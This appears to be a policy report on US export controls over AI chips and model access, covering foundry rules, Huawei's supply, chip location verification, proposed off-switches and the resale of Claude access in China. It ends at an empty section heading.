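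The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of these dies. Lennart Heim, then at the research institute RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, uses two dies, so the supply would have been enough for 1 to 1.5 million processors. By comparison, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Huawei could therefore keep selling processors that contained Taiwanese dies long after TSMC stopped supplying it.

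Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The US government had acted much faster to restrict the trade itself. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued its due-diligence rule for foundries.

### The foundry rule and its revisions

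Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gives several reasons why a foundry isn't hard to deceive, even though it handles every design it manufactures. A contract may forbid the foundry to examine the customer's design file, and even an engineer who reads the file can find it hard to work out how fast the chip will be. A customer can also order a modest die and have another company package it into a more powerful product. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) adds that BIS was concerned about designers who misstated their chips' purpose as well as their performance.

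Since October 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. That threshold was too high. Nvidia's A100 has 54.2 billion transistors, and a slightly smaller chip of the same design, with 49 billion, would have a TPP of about 4,500 and the A100's performance density of 6.0. Such a chip would fall into the most tightly controlled class without triggering the warning.

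The January 2025 rule replaced reliance on suspicion with a presumption that logic chips made on 16- or 14-nanometre or more advanced processes are restricted. BIS used the process and a limit of 30 billion transistors as criteria because both are easier to check than performance. A foundry always knows which process it used and can work out the transistor count with the packaging company.

Designers could count as authorised, and so vouch for their own chips, if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or a country on either of two lists of American partners, and had no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They also had to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. From April 13, 2026, designers would have to apply for full approval, and would lose their authorised status 180 days after applying.

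Six days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved it to December 31. Designers needed more time to apply and officials needed more time to process the applications, according to the bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). A company that applies on the last day can remain authorised until late June 2027.

The transistor test could also let through chips that would otherwise be restricted. Half an A100 would have about 27 billion transistors, which is under the limit, but its performance density would still make it a restricted chip. BIS dealt with this in November 2026 by restricting who could use the test. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), designers can no longer rely on a transistor count if they or their ultimate parent are in China, the other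 countries that already faced licence requirements for advanced chips, or the five countries added that month. Unless such a designer is approved or authorised, the foundry generally needs a licence to ship the chip anywhere in the world.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. Being small is no longer enough for a Malaysian company with no track record to get an advanced chip made. But the test still depends on knowing a chip designer's ultimate parent, which a front company has a strong incentive to hide.

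The effects were immediate. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained licences. That would leave most Chinese designers with 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are far less suitable for AI. TSMC said only that it would comply with applicable rules.

Companies outside China were also affected. TSMC held back shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checked them, according to a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC has not confirmed, relayed in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). Israel is on neither list of partners, so its designers can't be authorised and need full approval, Holland & Knight note. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026) expects Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies to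 suffer.

The presumption had covered phone, television and car chips since January 2025, although Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* presents the new rule as extending the controls to them. Before the rule, a foundry could usually clear such chips by counting their transistors. In May 2025, for example, the Chinese company Xiaomi launched a phone with a 3-nanometre processor from TSMC that has 19 billion transistors. A similar chip from a Chinese designer would now need approval or a licence, even though phone processors are unsuitable for AI data centres. BIS has accepted a much larger burden on lawful trade to make the rule harder to evade.

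### Memory, tools and stockpiling

A Chinese chip designer that loses access to TSMC can turn to SMIC, China's leading foundry, which has been on the Entity List since 2020. But SMIC depends on foreign machines, and an AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies weren't making in volume. On December 2, 2024, BIS tightened its controls on both the machines and the memory.

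The memory control covers any stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area. A stack of HBM2E, a generation already several years old, delivers about 460 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or 4.2 per square millimetre. BIS therefore set the limit low enough to cover every stack in production, and left no room for a product like the H20 just below it.

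The tool controls added 24 types of chipmaking equipment. They also covered machines made abroad that were built with American technology or contained chips that required it, though BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries. BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List at the same time. Many tool restrictions apply only to factories that make "advanced-node" chips, so the definition of that term determines which factories lose their suppliers. Holland & Knight (2024) list the criteria, which include logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or less and flash memory with at least 128 layers.

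Chinese companies anticipated the controls. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, and that China had provided about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from such memory in the first half of the year. After BIS published the rule, sellers still had until December 31 to comply with the memory control. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks, which would be enough for about 1.6 million 910C processors at eight stacks each.

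Chinese companies also spent about $50 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, roughly a third more than the year before. China accounted for nearly half of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography tools, in the first three quarters of 2024, up from 29 per cent in 2023. Some of this wasn't stockpiling. ASML said it was filling a backlog of older orders, and China was building many factories for simpler chips that the controls didn't cover.

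Stockpiling memory delays the effect of a control only until the stockpile runs out. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which would take 4.8 million stacks of memory. At that rate, even 13 million stacks would last less than three years. A stockpile of tools lasts much longer because a factory can use a machine for many years, but the machines need spare parts and servicing, which BIS also restricts.

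### Applied Materials

Some toolmakers tried to keep selling to China by reorganising their production. In September 2020 BIS told the American company Applied Materials that it needed a licence to send certain goods to SMIC. Citing the settlement, Kharon (2026), a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, reports that Applied feared losing $1 billion of business a year while it waited for a licence. Applied began building its ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, partly in the United States, then had its South Korean subsidiary finish them and ship them to SMIC.

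Applied reasoned that a machine "substantially transformed" in Korea was no longer American and so fell outside the control. That principle comes from customs law, where it helps decide which tariff applies, and the export regulations don't contain it. BIS concluded that Applied had broken the control, which led to the $252 million settlement of February 2026.

The subsidiary gave Applied no protection because US export controls apply to the goods, whoever ships them. Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) says that the penalty was the legal maximum and that the settlement required the company to dismiss the compliance staff responsible for the shipments. For large sales the maximum is twice the value of the goods, which implies that the shipments were worth about $126 million.

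Becker's approach gives a rough idea of how much a penalty of that size deters. Applied's gross margin was about 47 per cent, so each $100 of sales earned $47 in gross profit and risked a fine of $200. The company kept the proceeds of the sale, unlike a smuggler whose cargo is seized. On these figures, breaking the rule is profitable unless the chance of a fine exceeds 47/200, or about 24 per cent. If the fine comes five years after the sale and the company discounts future costs at 8 per cent a year, that threshold rises to about 35 per cent. The calculation leaves out legal costs, damage to the company's reputation and the risk of BIS cutting off its exports. It also assumes that managers weigh the odds of being caught, whereas BIS found that Applied had misread the law.

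The settlement came more than five years after the letter. BIS normally has five years to bring a case and has asked Congress for ten. A longer period would let it pursue more old violations but wouldn't speed up investigations, and SMIC would have the machines in the meantime. In the first four months of 2026 BIS also settled with three smaller companies over dealings with SMIC, for about $1.5 million each. One of them, Coastal PVA Technology, had no formal export compliance procedures and hadn't known it needed a licence to sell SMIC ordinary cleaning brushes.

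### What Chinese companies can make

There is no reliable public figure for China's total output of AI chips. The available numbers are mostly company plans and outside estimates, and analysts don't always say whether they are counting dies or finished processors. Bloomberg reported that Huawei's plans for 2026 included up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. Many Ascend processors contain two dies, so the number of processors would be much smaller.

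DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT processors at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei has also brought forward the successor, the 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter. The table compares the two with Nvidia's chips, using specifications Huawei announced in September 2025. These are plans, and independent tests of the chips may give lower figures.

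| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | 16,000 | 9,600 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

On paper, the 960DT will match the processing power of Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, and will have much faster memory. DeepSeek's 160,000 processors would have the same total TPP as about 81,000 H200s. But DeepSeek wants them for running models, where memory speed often matters more, and their total memory speed would equal that of about 133,000 H200s. Chinese laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training.

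Huawei makes up for weaker processors by connecting more of them. The company says its "SuperPod" systems will soon link as many as 100,000. This uses more electricity and more of the chips and memory that are in short supply.

Memory may be the tightest limit on China's own chip supply. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary working memory, has reportedly begun early production runs of one type of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei designs its own but won't say who manufactures it, so outsiders can't tell how much comes from new Chinese production and how much from old stock. CXMT also has a commercial reason to hold back. It earned a gross margin of 85 per cent on its main products in the first half of 2026, and high-bandwidth memory is harder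 to make and would take up some of the same factory space.

Equipment also limits China's chip production. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine patterns in a single step, and ASML has never been allowed to sell those machines to China. Chinese factories use older deep-ultraviolet machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. A company backed by Huawei has built a prototype of an advanced deep-ultraviolet machine, but analysts cited by 田 in *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」* think it is several years from the standard ASML achieves in volume production.

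Huawei says it can't meet demand. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, told reporters in September 2026 that AI chips, memory and optical parts were all scarce, and that the company could export only very small quantities. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that he also said Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in sales within China. That could have happened despite the shortages, because Nvidia was selling very little there.

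Market share is therefore a poor guide to how much China can make. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are expected to gain ground on Nvidia, and Morgan Stanley forecasts that domestic firms will have 86 per cent of the Chinese market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. Suppose Chinese companies sold 40 units and foreign companies sold 60. If foreign sales fell to 6.5 units and Chinese output didn't grow, the domestic share would rise from 40 to 86 per cent, but China's total supply would fall by more than half.

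### Beijing's own restrictions

The Chinese government has helped reduce Nvidia's sales. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 to resume in July 2025, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. In September, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres would have to use domestic AI chips. In 2026, Chinese customs held up shipments of the H200.

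Companies also have their own reasons to prefer Huawei. Xu concedes its chips are less powerful but says customers can count on getting them. A company that relied on Nvidia would have seen its legal supply stop, resume and stop again between April 2025 and November 2026. Each change, including those that loosened the controls, made a weaker chip with a dependable supply more attractive.

China has also imposed its own export controls. On December 3, 2024, the day after the American memory and tool rules, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optics and weapons. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and many precision machines. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines an even larger share.

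China took its largest step on October 9, 2025, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries. It announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. Chinese officials would review sales for advanced chipmaking case by case. The rule closely resembled the American controls on foreign-made goods but had a far lower threshold. In November each government suspended its new rule for a year as part of a trade truce.

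This is the clearest case in which a counter-control reversed an American escalation, although the truce also covered tariffs and other disputes. Such pressure is most useful as a threat, because if China cut off rare earths for long, other countries would have more reason to open their own mines and refineries, just as chip controls have given China more reason to make its own chips. Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that Beijing has extended its pause on export controls for gallium, germanium and antimony, but only until January 27, 2027.

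China introduced new export controls on advanced robots and their parts on November 30, 2026, two weeks after the American rule on foundries and data centres. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that China cited national security. Beijing had threatened countermeasures against the American rule, but the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

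### Did the controls create the rival supply chain?

Critics such as Jensen Huang blame the controls for Huawei's rise, and they can cite how Chinese buyers behaved. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies bought Nvidia's chips because they were better and came with familiar software. Once the US banned the best of these chips, the companies had to help Huawei improve its products. ServerNews links Beijing's strongest push for domestic chips to the H20 ban of 2025.

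Defenders of the controls reply that China had already decided to pursue self-sufficiency in chips. It set up a national investment fund for chipmaking in 2014 and published ambitious self-sufficiency targets in 2015, and Huawei launched its first Ascend processors in 2018 and 2019. In their view, the controls deprived China of foreign chips while it had no good replacement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) has evidence for both sides. It says that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, and that China responded to the controls on tools by paying for research, new factories and domestic toolmakers.

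The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about what the government wanted and the other about what companies bought. Before 2022 the government could pay for factories, but it couldn't easily persuade Alibaba or ByteDance to use a worse chip. The early dates are also weaker evidence than they look, because in 2019 Huawei designed the first Ascend 910 itself but still relied on a foreign factory, TSMC, to make it. The United States had also cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE for several months in 2018, so some of the later Chinese effort was a response to American controls that had nothing to do with AI.

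Purchasing records would help separate the explanations. If private companies' orders for Chinese AI chips rose sharply after October 2022, October 2023 and April 2025, and stayed close to their earlier trend in between, the controls probably caused much of the shift. If orders followed government funding and procurement rules instead, industrial policy would be the better explanation. Few companies publish these figures, and since 2025 Beijing's pressure on buyers has made the two effects hard to tell apart.

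CXMT's growth suggests that Chinese manufacturers can gain ground without a ban on competing imports. The company had 9.5 per cent of worldwide revenue from working memory in the second quarter of 2026, and most of what it sells is ordinary memory that Chinese customers could also buy freely from Samsung or SK Hynix. The evidence is imperfect, because a worldwide boom in memory prices also helped CXMT, and some customers may have chosen a Chinese supplier in case the controls spread.

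Controls on chips and controls on tools also have opposite effects on the Chinese chip industry. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on lithography machines and memory limits how many of them it can supply. In late 2026 Huawei has more orders than it can fill, as one would expect with both bans in place. If the tool controls fail, because Chinese machines become good enough or because smugglers and subsidiaries bring in foreign ones, Huawei will be able to supply the large home market that the chip controls have secured for it.

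## Chips that report their location

Export officials learn where most chips are from documents written by buyers or sellers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who says BIS has "no reliable way" of knowing where chips end up after the first export. Visits to data centres are of limited help, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case showed. Supporters of location verification want chips to provide evidence of their location by answering messages from trusted servers. By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported chips, and Nvidia had told some of its customers to install location software.

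### How a response time limits distance

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method most supporters favour. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and returns the signature. The server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new, and no other chip can produce it, because the key is secret.

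Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. They have to go out and come back, so

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cable detours, network equipment and the time the chip needs to sign all lengthen the round trip. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, so they don't invalidate the limit. Radio signals through air are faster, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious official would allow for 1,500 km.

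Suppose an exporter declares that some servers are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from one of their chips in 4 milliseconds, so the chip is within 400 km of Singapore, or 600 km on the cautious assumption. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, so the chip can't be there.

A reply that takes 40 milliseconds is much less informative. The chip could be in China or on a congested network in Johor. Repeated slow replies are a reason to send an inspector, but they don't prove that the chip has moved. A fast reply to a different landmark would prove it. If a server in Hong Kong got an answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 400 km of Hong Kong, so it couldn't be in Malaysia.

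The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China.

A chip's location also doesn't identify its user. A chip in Johor reports the same location whether its operator rents it to a Malaysian bank or to a Chinese AI company. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) also points out this limit. Location checks can therefore help against smuggling, but for rentals BIS still depends on data centres to check their customers. If a chip is switched off or disconnected, it reports nothing, and officials know only where it last was.

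Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found response-time checks more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommended adding a small number of inspections. Inspectors can use missing or slow replies to choose which sites to visit, then find out why a chip isn't answering. A replica server would also fail the response-time check, because it has no key to sign with.

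### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would require chips in the main controlled classes to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In its AI Action Plan two months later, the White House endorsed the general idea and told the government to explore location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

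The bill doesn't require response-time checks. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that companies could use inspections or sworn statements instead. Inspections would suit data centres kept offline for security. Sworn statements are harder to justify because smugglers already falsify paperwork. The bill's effect would therefore depend on which methods the Commerce Department accepts.

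In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the requirements as untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the House bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. He admits they never put it in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

The bill's prospects improved sharply after the Megaspeed scandal. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. He was the last congressional leader whose approval it needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. If it did so again, the Commerce Department would have to require a "location tracking or inventory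 monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad.

The same package includes two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and restrict remote access to them. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, whereas *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) had described an updated draft that would make it permanent. The Match Act would further restrict the chipmaking tools that foreign companies such as ASML can sell to China.

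The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would instead pay informants to help find smuggled chips. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, on the Indian news site Mangalorean, whistleblowers would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. On a fine the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million. An employee who helped falsify records can identify the real customer, which no chip can do.

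### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia had privately demonstrated location software by December 2025, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The software was an optional update that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program that sends data on each chip's temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can't change the machine's settings.

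According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the service also checks cryptographically, every day or on demand, that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. But it does this only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not for H100s and H200s, the chips in Operation Gatekeeper. Customers can also view their machines by location, but the introduction doesn't explain how the service would detect a false location.

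Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the software would do little against smuggling as long as operators could decline to install it. Nvidia has since limited that choice. In November 2026 it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, just before Jensen Huang testified to Congress, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

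Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that customers will use the software to show BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia has given no timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it hasn't announced penalties for companies that refuse. The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, fewer than the 150,000 BIS had approved for Tencent alone. The requirement also misses front companies that pose as another kind of business.

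No company or government agency appears to have published results from a trial in which someone tried to deceive a location system. Transformer mentions a successful demonstration on H100s. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Both examples suggest that the technology works when the chip's owner cooperates, but a smuggler has a strong incentive not to cooperate.

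### Locating a chip and switching it off

Nvidia's software can't disable a chip, and the Chip Security Act wouldn't require it to. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it, quotes a clause saying the bill doesn't require anything that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch". Foster plans to introduce a separate bill in 2027 that would go further. Under it, companies would need a licence to run advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

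*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. "Near-term" options need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

| Option | What it would do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Let an inspector confirm that chips are present | Deployable now |
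| Response-time checks in software | Limit how far a chip can be from a server | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Do the same for an owner who may attack the chip | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Count the operations a chip performs | Requires R&D |
| Built-in off-switch | Stop a chip that has no valid licence | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Let an authority act against a chip after its sale | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
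| On-chip networking limits | Stop buyers joining chips into large clusters | Speculative |

The ratings come from a review of published work, not from tests, and the one for response-time checks relies heavily on a single paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may be able to make enough advanced chips of its own to avoid the system altogether.

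In one of the off-switch designs Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Networking limits would instead allow fast connections only within an approved group of chips. These limits are becoming less useful as developers learn to train models over slower connections. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

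Switching chips off would deter smugglers more than locating them would. The break-even model assumed that a smuggler who is caught loses the cargo. If a location check finds the chips only after delivery, the smuggler has already been paid, and the expected profit per chip is m − pf. With a markup (m) of 0.5 and a penalty (f) of 1, smuggling is then profitable until the chance of being caught (p) reaches 50 per cent, up from 20 per cent in the original example. A remote off-switch would lower the markup, because buyers would pay less for a chip that might stop working. Location data can still hurt a smuggler who needs more chips, since the seller can refuse the next order.

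### China's response to a control that didn't exist

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged back doors in the chip, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get into a device or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims by unnamed American experts that the technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and soon afterwards campaigned publicly against kill switches too.

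Congress hadn't voted on the Chip Security Act at that point, and Nvidia hadn't released its location software. The original bill probably wouldn't have covered the H20, which fell below the limits for the controlled classes. But the proposal alone gave Beijing a security argument against an American chip that was legal to buy. It's hard to tell how seriously Chinese officials took the risk, because they also wanted companies to buy domestic chips.

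The suspicion had some basis, since IAPS had suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in restricted places, and Foster said in May 2025 that he wanted to keep unlicensed chips from starting. The clause against kill switches addresses the objection to the current bill, but a company that expects to use its chips for five years also has to consider what a later Congress might require.

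Ansari expects other countries that import chips to object too, because remote disabling would give the United States power over their data centres. Researchers have suggested that several governments should have to agree before anyone can disable a chip, though nobody has worked out such a system in detail. For now, buyers outside China have few alternatives to American chips, since Huawei can export very little.

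### Security flaws, privacy, cost and older chips

Nvidia has argued that people could deceive location checks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software is easier to fool than tamper-resistant hardware, but replies that a large smuggling project would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. Ansari similarly concludes that physically attacking chips one by one is uneconomic on that scale, even for a government. On this view, a realistic aim is for tampering to leave traces that an inspector can find. The reply is convincing for attacks that take work on each chip, but weaker for a flaw in shared software, which could affect every chip at once until the manufacturer fixed it. Such a flaw would also do more damage in an off-switch than in a location check, because an attacker could shut down a data centre rather than just mislead an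 official.

The privacy risk depends on what the software collects. An approximate location reveals little about a customer's business, but Fleet Intelligence also records power use and how busy each chip is. Ansari cites research in which a program used this kind of data to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. A response-time check doesn't need this data, so a regulator could require proof of location without it. Supporters of the bill add that companies, not the government, would do the checking, but this is less reassuring to cloud providers that also want to keep their business private from Nvidia.

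The IAPS paper estimates that setting up and maintaining a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost under $1 million over several years. That is less than the price of 29 H100s at $35,000 each. Investigating missed checks could cost more. If a million chips took part and one in a thousand missed its checks because of a repair or a network fault, officials would have to sort 1,000 innocent cases from the suspicious ones. Nvidia could also face new compliance costs, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

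Chips already sold are the hardest to cover. The original bill applied to chips before export. A software update could add location checks to some older models, but their owners would have to install it, and someone with smuggled H100s in China won't. An owner in Malaysia who refuses may have an innocent reason, but BIS could still use the refusal to help decide where to inspect.

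## Who may use a model: bans, identity checks and vetted access

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can check its users, because each request comes from an account and an internet address. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, began by refusing users in certain countries. They have since added checks on payment cards, company ownership and identity documents. Many users in China have kept their access through resellers. For models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the companies approve some customers one organisation at a time. In June 2026 the US government briefly took over these approvals.

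### From location to identity

| Date | Step | Whom it was meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT without supporting China, and asks new users for a phone number from a supported country | People in China signing up directly |
| 2023 | Paid plans require a card and billing address outside China | People in China who had an account and wanted a stronger model |
| July 2024 | OpenAI blocks requests from China through its application programming interface (API), the channel software uses to reach a model | Developers in China using accounts opened elsewhere |
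| April 2025 | OpenAI starts asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they use some of its strongest models through the API | Anonymous organisations that misuse or copy models |
| September 2025 | Anthropic bars companies more than half owned by companies in China and other unsupported regions | Subsidiaries in permitted countries |
| April 2026 | Anthropic asks selected users for a photo ID and a live selfie | People using false details or other people's accounts |

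OpenAI announced the 2024 cut-off about two weeks in advance. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu and the Chinese start-up Zhipu were offering OpenAI's customers free usage and help with switching. Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to eligible business customers in China through its own cloud, so developers there that were large enough could still use them lawfully.

Anthropic's ownership ban of September 5, 2025 dealt with avoidance. Until then, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary was within the rules, because the terms of service restricted access only by location. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operated. After the ban, a subsidiary that wanted to keep its account had to resort to evasion by hiding its owner. BIS suspended its own half-ownership rule, the Affiliates Rule, after less than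 two months as part of a trade truce. Anthropic kept its ban, although an executive told the Financial Times it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A private company doesn't negotiate over tariffs or rare earths, so its rules are less likely to be traded away in such a deal.

Each new identity check requires something harder to fake than the one before, from a phone number to a face. But all of these checks are done on the person who opens the account, and someone else may use it.

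### The resale market

Zilan Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (May 2026) describes how access to Anthropic's Claude models is sold openly on Chinese shopping sites and messaging apps. Sellers run relay servers outside China, called "transfer stations", which pass customers' requests to Anthropic under the sellers' own accounts. Customers include professors, students, hobbyists, programmers and companies that build the model into their own products, and some buy in bulk and resell. Anthropic and the White House have blamed networks of false accounts for campaigns to copy American models, but Qian found that most of the market has nothing to do with the few laboratories capable of such copying.

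Resellers usually charge 1 yuan (about 14 cents) for usage that Anthropic sells for $1, a discount of about 86 per cent. Qian gives a range of 70 to 90 per cent. Smuggled chips sell at a markup because they are scarce, but resold model access is cheaper than the lawful product because the sellers don't pay the full price either. Some exploit promotional offers and some may use stolen credentials, according to the security company Team Cymru. Others share flat-fee monthly subscriptions among many customers. Sellers may also make money from the logs of what their customers type, which Qian says may have become a commodity for purposes from model training to fraud.

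Suspending accounts sooner can raise a reseller's break-even price more than making sign-up costlier. In a made-up example, a subscription costs $200 a month and allows usage that would cost $2,000 through the API. A reseller who sells all of it breaks even at 10 per cent of the official price. If an identity check adds $30 to the cost of each account, the break-even price rises to 11.5 per cent (230/2,000). If Anthropic instead suspends the account after half a month, the reseller can sell only $1,000 worth of usage and must charge 20 per cent to break even. Faster suspensions matter less to a reseller who pays almost nothing for accounts, because replacing them is cheap.

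Each new check has brought a new kind of specialist into the market. Qian describes separate businesses that supply phone numbers, payment cards, finished accounts and, since live checks began, identities. Almost nobody runs the whole chain. If Anthropic suspends a relay's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and another relay can take over the business. Chinese law may help keep the trade fragmented. AI services must register with the authorities. Relays don't register, but officials mostly ignore the small ones, so a relay becomes risky to run when it grows large.

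Resellers were still charging about a tenth of the official price a month after Anthropic began asking for selfies. This is weak evidence that the identity checks failed, because Anthropic applied them only to selected users and Qian doesn't give a series of prices from before and after. A rise from 10 to 12 per cent of the official price would be hard to notice in a market with so many sellers.

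Lawful sales would also shrink this market less than they would shrink the market for smuggled chips. In the break-even model, licensed chips reduce smuggling because they lower the markup. If Anthropic opened its service to China at the normal price, relays would still be far cheaper. The relays would lose customers who care about reliability or privacy, but would probably keep the students and hobbyists.

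### How many relays are there?

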